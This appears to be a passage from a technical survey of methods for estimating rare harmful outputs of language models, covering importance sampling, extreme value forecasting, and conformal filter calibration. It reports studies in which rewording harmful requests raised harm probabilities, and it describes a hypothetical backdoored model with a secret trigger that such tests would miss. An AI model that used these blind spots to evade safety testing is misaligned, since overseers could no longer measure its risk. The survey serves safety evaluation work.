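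Suppose a user asks for help stealing a password, and the tested sampler openly explains how with probability 0.0001. The proposal does so with probability 0.2 and is 2,000 times as likely to produce each such reply, so each has weight $w = 0.0005$. Out of 500 replies from the proposal, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$. The number of harmful replies typically differs from 100 by about 9, so the typical error is about 9 percent. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million runs for the same accuracy, and 500 direct runs would have a 95 percent chance of producing no harmful replies.

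Now suppose the tested sampler also does harm, with probability 0.0003, by writing a warning about password theft that explains the whole method. The true harm probability is then 0.0004. The proposal nearly always complies openly, and writes such a warning only once in a million replies. In 99.95 percent of tests, none of the 500 replies is a warning, and the estimate is still about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. The error estimated from the spread of the data is still 9 percent, so the tester has no sign that anything is missing. In the other 0.05 percent of tests, a warning turns up with a weight of 300, and the estimate jumps to about 0.6. These rare jumps bring the average up to 0.0004, so the estimate is still unbiased.

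Importance sampling does support a guarantee in one direction. The estimate is never negative and its mean is at most $p$, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $p/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The tester can therefore claim, with error chance $\delta$, that

$$p \ge \delta\,\hat p$$

For $\hat p = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the harm probability is at least 5 in a million. This holds even if the proposal can't produce some harms, because missing them only lowers the mean of the estimate. A few hundred samples can therefore show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

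The tester can get an upper bound by limiting the weights. For example, the tester could toss a coin before each reply to choose between the tested sampler and the proposal. Every output is then at least half as likely as under the tested sampler, so no weight exceeds 2. But a harm that the proposal never produces can appear only in the half of the runs that use the tested sampler. Bounding its probability therefore takes about twice as many runs as the direct test that importance sampling was meant to replace.

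### Harmful replies from models that usually refuse

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without jailbreaks. To find out how rare harmful replies were, they first sampled each of five models directly, 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, and used a classifier to identify harmful replies. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

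| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more.

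The judge's false alarms could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. But only 17.9 percent of Olmo's requests had a flagged reply, so if the judge errs equally often on every model, its false alarm rate can't be much above 2 in 100,000. Most of the increase for Llama 3.1 8B would then be real.

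Angell and colleagues built the proposal distribution by altering each model to refuse less often and blending the result with the original. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that it estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts, with a larger reduction in samples for the rarer of the two.

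These comparisons test only the more common harms, because they leave out requests for which direct sampling found nothing harmful. When the probability is one in 10,000, the direct estimate rests on about one harmful reply in 10,000, which is consistent with a true probability anywhere from 2.5 to 560 in a million. The paper also lists much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which are too small to check by direct sampling.

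The method can still miss a kind of harm. Blending the two models at every token keeps all the original's outputs possible, but it can make some of them much less likely. With an equal blend, a 20-token passage can be up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) times less likely under the proposal than under the original. Angell and colleagues chose one blend for each model by comparing candidates on a tenth of the requests. The comparison used only the harmful replies that the candidates produced, so a kind of harm that none of them produced had no effect on the choice.

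They then tested how much the wording of a request matters. Grok-3, another language model, wrote 25 variants of each of 309 of the harmful requests, with much the same meaning and no attempt at a jailbreak. The estimated harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst variant. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that the variants with the highest estimates produced harm sooner. A harm probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another, so testers also need methods that cover many prompts.

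### When the rare event is the prompt

Importance sampling can also search over prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew prompts at random and ran small models at temperature zero, so that the only randomness was in the prompt. Each prompt was a string of independently chosen tokens, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. As a stand-in for harm, they used the event that the model's highest-scoring next token is one particular token. The probability of this event over such prompts corresponds to a harm rate.

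They chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and measured those probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ prompts, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method could use only $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536, which is too few for direct sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Their two importance sampling methods change the distribution of prompts to make the event more common. One raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target token's score. The other starts from a prompt and changes one token at a time, favoring changes that increase the score. Both have to find prompts that trigger the event, which makes them a form of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to discover its faults. If they find none, the estimate is zero.

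A search for a prompt that produces a rare output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt with a given hash. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability of any particular value as $2^{-256}$ without finding a prompt that produces it.

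Quadratic Logit Decomposition estimates how often a model would produce a rare target token. A model computes its token scores from an internal list of numbers called its final activation vector. The method records this vector for many random prompts and splits each vector into two parts, one of which points in a direction that favors the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token.

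The combination is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton choose the parts so that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, although $x$ determines $x^2$. If large values of the two parts occur together more or less often than they would if the parts were independent, the estimate will be wrong, and the error is likely to be greatest for the rarest events.

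In Wu and Hilton's experiments, both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which in turn beat the best constant guess. However, because their measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero, they adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A safety team would not know the true probabilities of the harms it wants to estimate.

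### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods without this adjustment, using an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also tested their own version of *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

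Suppose a score $s$ measures how close the model is to the event, which occurs when $s$ reaches $\tau$. For levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$, the probability is

$$P(s\ge\tau)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

If each factor is 1/2, thirty levels give $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. The method starts with perhaps 1,000 random cases and sets $L_1$ at their median score. It replaces the lower-scoring half with copies of the upper half, then randomly changes the cases, rejecting any change that takes a score below $L_1$. It repeats these steps on the new cases, with a higher level each time, until the level reaches $\tau$.

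Each factor is easy to estimate because half the cases pass. If the cases at every level were independent, each factor would add about 1/1,000 to the squared relative error. After thirty levels, the typical error would be $\sqrt{30/1000}$, or 17 percent. Direct sampling would need about 36 billion runs to match that error. In practice, copies stay similar unless the random changes move them far enough apart, so the real error is larger.

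Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activation vectors instead of prompts, because a vector can be changed by a tiny amount, while changing even one token can alter a prompt a great deal. They track the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. The random changes must keep the vectors typical of real prompts. To define "typical", they rescale the vectors from a sample of prompts and fit a separate heavy-tailed probability distribution to each coordinate.

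The estimate is therefore the probability of the event under the fitted distribution, and its accuracy depends on how well the curves describe vectors far more extreme than any in the sample. Splitting could also reach a vector that no prompt produces. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to the shape of the fitted curves and found little evidence that the random changes caused them.

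On models with one to four layers, splitting gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted the same, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods did about equally well on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more. A team deciding whether to release a model might well prefer a method that tends to overestimate harm.

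The true probabilities in this comparison are also uncertain. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in $2^{32}$ runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu note that this error is small compared with the errors of the methods. They describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

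A developer may have 1,000 test prompts and expect 100,000 similar ones in deployment. The most dangerous of the 100,000 will probably be worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting how much worse. The method calculates the harm probability $p(x)$ of each test prompt and extrapolates from the highest values. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

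The method first converts each harm probability into a score,

$$s=-\ln(-\ln p(x))$$

which rises as $p(x)$ rises. Let $S(s)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $s$. The highest score among $m$ independent prompts is at most $s$ with probability $(1-S(s))^m$. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard curves once rescaled. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel curve, so that

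$$(1-S(s))^m\approx\exp\left(-e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

for some constants $\mu$ and $\beta$. For high scores $S$ is small, so $\ln(1-S)$ is close to $-S$. Taking logarithms twice then gives

$$\ln S(s)\approx-\frac{s-\mu}{\beta}-\ln m$$

This is a straight line in $s$. Let $s_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives $s_n \approx \mu+\beta\ln(n/m)$, so the score rises by the same amount each time $n$ grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and use it to estimate $s_n$ for a larger $n$.

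Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose this factor is 0.7 and $-\ln p$ is 20 for the one-in-100 prompt.

| Rank of the prompt | −ln p | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 8 in ten million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.8 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |

A test of 1,000 prompts would cover only the first two rows and, with one reply per prompt, would almost certainly find no harmful replies. The line predicts that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one whose replies are harmful one time in a thousand.

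To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In the main experiments, they measured the probability that a tested model would answer with one particular sentence containing dangerous information. Software can calculate this probability exactly in a single pass, so these experiments test the extrapolation without sampling error. But the probability of giving the same information in any wording is higher and harder to measure.

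Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 questions, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 and four Claude models, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

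In the wider range of settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the 72 percent were each off by at most one. The average error fell from about 2 orders of magnitude with 100 test questions to 1.3 with 1,000.

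In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 questions and checked each reply for a keyword. Their forecasts of when some question would get the keyword in more than half its replies were correct 75 percent of the time. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and never finds the keyword for most questions, so they suggest importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later used.

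The forecast assumes that the straight line continues to hold for prompts nobody has tested. Suppose someone has trained a model to do harm whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it. The ten worst prompts in a test of 1,000 would almost certainly not include the phrase, so the line fitted to them would be the same with or without this behavior. The forecast also requires deployment prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The experiments never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude.

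### Why total risk can grow faster than use

On a single prompt, 100 times as many runs produce 100 times as many expected harms. When every run uses a new prompt, the total can grow much faster if the harm probabilities have a *heavy tail*, meaning a few rare prompts are so dangerous that they account for most of the harm.

Suppose one prompt in ten has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to harm, and each group of prompts that is ten times rarer has a chance 100 times higher. All other prompts are harmless. The table shows the expected number of harms from typical samples of 100 and 10,000 prompts, with one reply to each.

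| Share of prompts | Harm probability | Harms in 100 prompts | Harms in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 0.00011 | 1.111 |

With 100 times as many prompts, the typical total of their harm probabilities is about 10,000 times larger. A developer who measured the harm probabilities of 100 prompts perfectly, and then multiplied the total by 100, would expect 0.011 harms from 10,000 prompts and get about one. The average harm rate is the same at both sample sizes, but about 90 percent of samples with 100 prompts include none from the two most dangerous groups, so most small tests miss nearly all the risk. Once a sample is large enough to include the most dangerous prompts regularly, the total grows only in proportion to the number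 of prompts.

Jones and colleagues allow for this by simulating a deployment. They draw most harm probabilities from the test results and the highest ones from the fitted line, then calculate the chance of at least one harmful reply. With 1,000 test questions, these forecasts were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when every prompt has a low harm probability, because small probabilities add up over many prompts just as they do over many runs of one prompt.

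Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their reworded requests. If a share $F$ of prompts have harm probabilities of at most $t$, then the highest harm probability among $n$ independent prompts exceeds $t$ with probability $1-F^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30 percent of the 7,725 variants and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent. This was an easy test because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split put variants of the same request in both.

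### Estimating from the weights without running the model

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Suppose each condition has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find a catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

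Butler and Finelli's objection to combining three separately written programs applies here too, since no feasible test could confirm that the conditions are independent to this accuracy. If a hidden common cause made all three conditions hold at once in one of every billion runs, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. The center's proposal therefore depends on using the network's structure, not test results, to show that the conditions are independent.

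Its central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network has an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. Averaging $n$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $V/n$, where $V$ is the variance of the output, so the algorithm's error must be no larger than this in the time those runs would take. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the structure instead of generalizing from examples.

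The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose an algorithm's only information about a network is a rough calculation that predicts an average output of 0. It then checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets the output 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as $100/2^n$, because the network's structure gives no known reason to expect the same output from the remaining inputs.

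As first stated, the principle is trivial, because the "explanation" could simply contain the average output. The center therefore requires the algorithm to answer a whole family of questions about the network and measures its error on a question chosen at random. The principle also guarantees only that an explanation exists. In a stronger version, a program can find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network, which would roughly double the total time needed.

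The center expects an algorithm that always matches sampling to do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to use. So far, its clearest success is with untrained networks, which have no such structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights. These are simple networks that alternate between taking weighted sums and applying a fixed function to each result. The inputs are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the usual bell curve.

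For a single unit, the calculation is exact. Suppose a unit computes $z = 3x_1+4x_2$ from two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then $z$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and the average output is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx1.995$$

Averaging 10,000 random runs would typically be wrong by about 0.03.

The inputs to later layers are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm describes each layer by its *cumulants*, a series of quantities that begins with the means and covariances. All higher cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero, so a layer's higher cumulants measure how far it is from Gaussian. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to a chosen order. Including higher orders makes the answer more accurate but takes longer.

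Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose fixed function is a polynomial. In experiments with the function from the example, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. But it often took longer to run, because nobody had optimized the code for the hardware.

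The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling with $N$ runs is nearly useless for probabilities well below $1/N$. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with an error of less than 30 percent.

The theorem bounds the squared error averaged over networks with random weights, so the estimate for any one network could be far off even if the average is small. Training also makes weights far from random. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian description and tracks the simplest departures from it, but in a trained network a few specific, more complex departures may matter most. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an explanation updated at every training step could identify which departures to track, but is still working on how to produce such an explanation.

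## Conformal guarantees for language model outputs

The methods described so far measure how much harm a model does as it stands. A developer can also filter the model's outputs and tighten the filter until the harm that gets through is below a chosen limit ε. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, uses a sample of labeled responses to choose how strict the filter should be. The guarantee holds for any model and any filter, but a poor filter has to block a lot of harmless text to meet it.

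### Ranking the next response among labeled ones

Suppose a developer draws 999 prompts from last month's customer questions, samples one response to each, and has a judge label every response. A classifier that uses little compute also gives each response a suspicion score. A filter blocks responses whose scores are high enough. Its only setting is its strictness λ, and raising λ lowers the score needed to block a response.

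For each labeled response, let $r$ be the lowest strictness at which the filtered system does no harm. This is $0$ for a harmless response and, for a harmful one, the strictness at which the filter starts to block it. The developer wants a strictness λ at least as high as the $r$ of the next, unlabeled response.

*Split conformal prediction* sorts the $n$ known values of $r$ and sets λ to the $k$-th smallest, where

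$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

"Split" means that the developer keeps these responses separate from the data used to train the classifier. With $n=999$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, $k$ is 950. If 80 of the 999 responses are harmful, 919 values are zero, and the 950th smallest value belongs to the 31st harmful response, counting from the easiest to block. At this setting, the filter blocks 31 of the harmful responses and lets 49 through. It also blocks any harmless responses that look equally suspicious.

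The proof assumes that the 999 labeled responses and the next one are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent. The next response's value is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, if we break ties at random. It can be above the $k$-th smallest labeled value only if it takes one of the top $n+1-k$ places, so

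$$P(r_{n+1}>\lambda)\le\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

In the example, this is 50/1,000, or 5 percent.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, but that accuracy determines how many responses the filter has to block. If the suspicion scores were random numbers, the filter would have to block about 39 percent of all responses to stop 31 of the 80 harmful ones.

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of possible answers, such as three diagnoses, that probably includes the right one. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, gives two reasons this is hard for generated text. There are too many possible texts to list, and each token depends on the tokens before it, so the tokens of a response are not exchangeable. Treating each whole response as one data point and calibrating a filter avoids both problems.

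### Losses between 0 and 1

Some harms come in degrees. Suppose the filter deletes private details from responses, and the loss is the share of those details that it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses of this kind. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on response $i$ at strictness λ, between 0 and 1, and suppose that a stricter filter never increases it. The developer picks the smallest λ for which

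$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

The extra 1 stands for the next response, as if it had the worst possible loss.

The proof uses λ*, the smallest setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most ε. λ* doesn't depend on the order of the responses, so by exchangeability the next response is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, and its expected loss at λ* is at most ε. The developer doesn't know the next response's loss, so the developer's rule assumes it is 1, though it may be lower. The rule therefore never picks a less strict setting than λ*, and a stricter setting can't increase the loss.

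When every loss is 0 or 1, this gives the same answer as split conformal prediction. If 49 harmful responses get through, the left side is $(49+1)/1{,}000 = 0.05$.

The rule can fail if a stricter filter sometimes increases the loss. One such loss is the share of false claims among those left after filtering, which rises when the filter deletes a true claim. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses of this kind, the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever ε the developer chose. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, which makes the filter delete more than it needs to. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average of the losses. Correcting only the average gives a lower curve but drops the extra 1 for the next response.

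*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that if the loss never rises with strictness, the choice of λ is *stable*, meaning that it still works when one response is left out of the data. The second shows that stability is enough for the guarantee. A loss that sometimes rises with strictness can therefore still have a guarantee if the choice of λ is stable for some other reason.

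### Protection against an unlucky calibration set

The guarantee so far is an average over calibration sets as well as over future responses, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. But a developer calibrates once and may then use the filter for months. In the example with 999 responses, the share of responses that are harmful and get through would typically be about 0.7 percentage points above or below 5 percent, depending on the calibration set. Nearly half of all calibration sets would produce a filter that exceeds the limit.

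*Conformal Risk Control* reports the same variation in an experiment with software that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the software missed, and the limit was 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average loss was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Some of this spread comes from the test sets, which had only 781 images each.

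*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) brings back the error chance δ. Its method finds a setting whose expected loss is at most ε, with a probability of at most δ that the calibration data lead to a wrong choice. It tests each setting on a list fixed in advance against the hypothesis that the setting's expected loss is above ε. For losses of 0 or 1, this test is the binomial calculation behind the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 999 responses, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, a setting passes if at most 38 harmful responses get through, so the filter must block 42 of the 80 harmful responses instead of 31.

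When there are many settings, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction or *fixed-sequence testing*. In fixed-sequence testing, the developer starts with the strictest setting, moves to laxer ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe setting in the sequence passes, and the probability of that is at most δ, so no correction is needed, however long the list. Learn then Test also works for several settings at once and for losses that sometimes rise with strictness, but it assumes independent data, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

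The choice of correction can make a large difference. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) used Learn then Test to delete false claims from image descriptions. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. There were 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, and correcting for all the thresholds weakened the bound from 10 to 17 percent. A shorter list of thresholds, fixed in advance and tested in sequence, would have avoided this. The bound also depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for two of the three tasks, and a person who checked 372 of those labels agreed with 86 percent of them.

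### When one prompt in a hundred carries all the harm

All these guarantees apply to the model and the filter together, averaged over prompts. The model without the filter may be far more harmful, and the filtered system may do harm every time it receives a particular prompt.

A model like the earlier model B always does harm on 1 percent of prompts and never on the others, so a calibration set of 999 responses contains about 10 harmful ones. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the method allows up to 49, so it sets the strictness to zero and the filter does nothing. The guarantee holds, since the 1 percent harm rate is below the 5 percent limit, but anyone who sends one of the dangerous prompts still gets a harmful response every time.

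With a stricter limit of $\varepsilon=0.005$, $k$ is 995 and the filter blocks 6 of the 10 harmful responses. The overall harm rate is then at most 0.5% on average, but this still allows harm on half of the dangerous prompts. Learn then Test wouldn't fix this, because it removes the averaging over calibration sets but not over prompts.

The developer can instead calibrate on the harmful responses alone. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for a system in which one model rewrites the instructions for another that controls a robot. Rewriting sometimes makes the robot perform worse, so the system needs a rule for when to keep the original instructions. The paper sets the rule's threshold using only cases in which rewriting did harm. The same rank argument then bounds the share of *harmful* cases that the rule lets through.

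In the example, the developer could set the strictness to the highest $r$ among the 10 harmful responses. A new harmful response would then get through with probability at most 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the overall harm rate would be below 0.1 percent. This would block more harmless text, because the harmful response that is hardest to catch now determines the setting. The bound applies to harmful responses as a group, so the classifier could still miss every harmful response to one particular prompt. Only repeated samples from that prompt could rule this out.

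### How many labels a rare harm needs

The extra 1 in the threshold rule limits how small ε can be. Even if every calibration response has zero loss, the left side of the rule is $1/(n+1)$, so $n$ must be at least $1/\varepsilon-1$. A limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labeled responses, and the filter must stop every harmful response among them if there are exactly that many. With fewer, no setting satisfies the rule, so the strictest one is used, which usually blocks everything.

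No other rule can avoid this limit without further assumptions. Suppose exactly one of $n+1$ responses is harmful, each is equally likely to be the harmful one, and the classifier scores it as no more suspicious than the rest. With probability $1/(n+1)$, the new response is the harmful one and all $n$ calibration responses are harmless. Any rule that lets the new response through whenever the calibration responses are all harmless therefore releases a harmful response with probability $1/(n+1)$.

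The table shows the smallest number of labeled responses needed for each limit, assuming nothing harmful gets through during calibration. Learn then Test needs about three times as many, which follows from the rule of three.

| Limit ε | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

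A developer can't reach the required sample size by adding harmful examples from red-teaming, because these wouldn't be exchangeable with the responses that users get. For rare harms, conformal methods therefore need at least as much sampling as repeated runs. Their advantage is that they also determine the filter's setting.

### Sets of answers and deleted claims

Most applications to language models have dealt with factual errors, which are common enough to calibrate on. The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) returns a set of answers that probably contains an acceptable one. It samples answers one at a time, discards any that are poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when its confidence in the set passes a threshold. The loss is 1 if no answer in the set is acceptable and 0 otherwise. If every answer had a 30 percent chance of being acceptable,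 independently of the others, nine would be enough for a 95 percent chance of success. In reality, an answer's chance of being acceptable is unknown and varies with the prompt, so Quach and colleagues calibrate the thresholds with Learn then Test.

The experiments tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt. The average loss stayed within the limit. The method requires extra samples, and its sets may be too long to be useful. It abstains if no combination of thresholds passes the test, which is more likely when the cap on samples is low. Good confidence scores reduce the number of samples needed and the size of the sets. On the trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's own probabilities gave sets less than half as large, on average, as a rule that only counted samples.

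This loss is unsuitable for safety, because it is zero for a set with one acceptable answer and nineteen harmful ones. Quach and colleagues also calibrate a second filter, which selects individual sentences and has a loss of 1 if any selected sentence is wrong.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies that kind of loss to a single response. GPT-4 splits its response into separate claims and scores each one. The best scoring method counts how many of five alternative responses contain the same claim. The system deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text. The loss is 1 if any remaining claim is unsupported and 0 otherwise. An empty response counts as correct, so a high enough threshold always brings the loss to 0.

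Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 responses for each of three tasks. Only about a quarter of the biographies were free of errors at first, and raising this to about 80 percent required deleting roughly half of their claims. An improvement of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims in answers to questions typed into a search engine, and about a tenth in solutions to math problems.

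With datasets this small, the results depend heavily on which responses are used for calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average share of correct responses was very close to the target, but the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 responses. With 25 calibration responses, the method can't certify an error rate below 1/26, or about 4 percent.

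Deleting a claim can damage an argument if later claims rely on it, as when a math solution loses its third step but keeps a fourth that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to form a coherent whole. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies a similar claim-by-claim check to harmful content while the model is still writing, and switches to a safer way of sampling if the model gets stuck. Its calibration can either bound the risk for a chosen setting or list settings that meet a chosen bound.

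### Choosing among whole responses

Another way to keep a response coherent is to accept or reject it as a whole. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the scores of a response's claims and samples only from responses for which this product reaches a threshold. The loss measures false claims, and the guarantee holds on average over calibration data, prompts and the random choice of response.

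On some prompts, the model may almost never produce a response that passes. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add an abstention, such as "I don't know", with a small fixed weight β, so the system abstains mostly on prompts that the model handles badly. If β is 0.1 and 60 percent of the model's responses to a prompt pass, the system abstains with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.9\times0.6)$, or 16 percent. If only 5 percent pass, it abstains 69 percent of the time.

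In the idealized version of the method, which assumes that the share of passing responses is known exactly, a smaller β raises the smallest possible ε. The extra term in the threshold rule is $1/(\beta(n+1))$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the smallest possible ε is ten times larger than before. The practical version estimates the share from a batch of samples, and its guarantee applies to picking a response from such a batch. On biographies and math problems, the method stayed close to the target error rate and gave more useful responses than deleting claims did.

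The average loss can be low even when the worst responses are very bad. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) control the average of the worst few percent of losses, known as conditional value-at-risk. Suppose people rate the toxicity of 100 responses from 0 to 1. If 95 get 0 and the other five get 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the overall average is 0.02, but the average of the worst 5 percent is 0.4.

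The system samples several candidates for each prompt and keeps those that a classifier scores below a toxicity threshold. The loss for a prompt is the worst *human* rating among the candidates kept, so the system can return any of them. Calibration requires human ratings of every candidate for every calibration prompt. Once deployed, the system must generate extra samples, and it declines to answer if no candidate passes.

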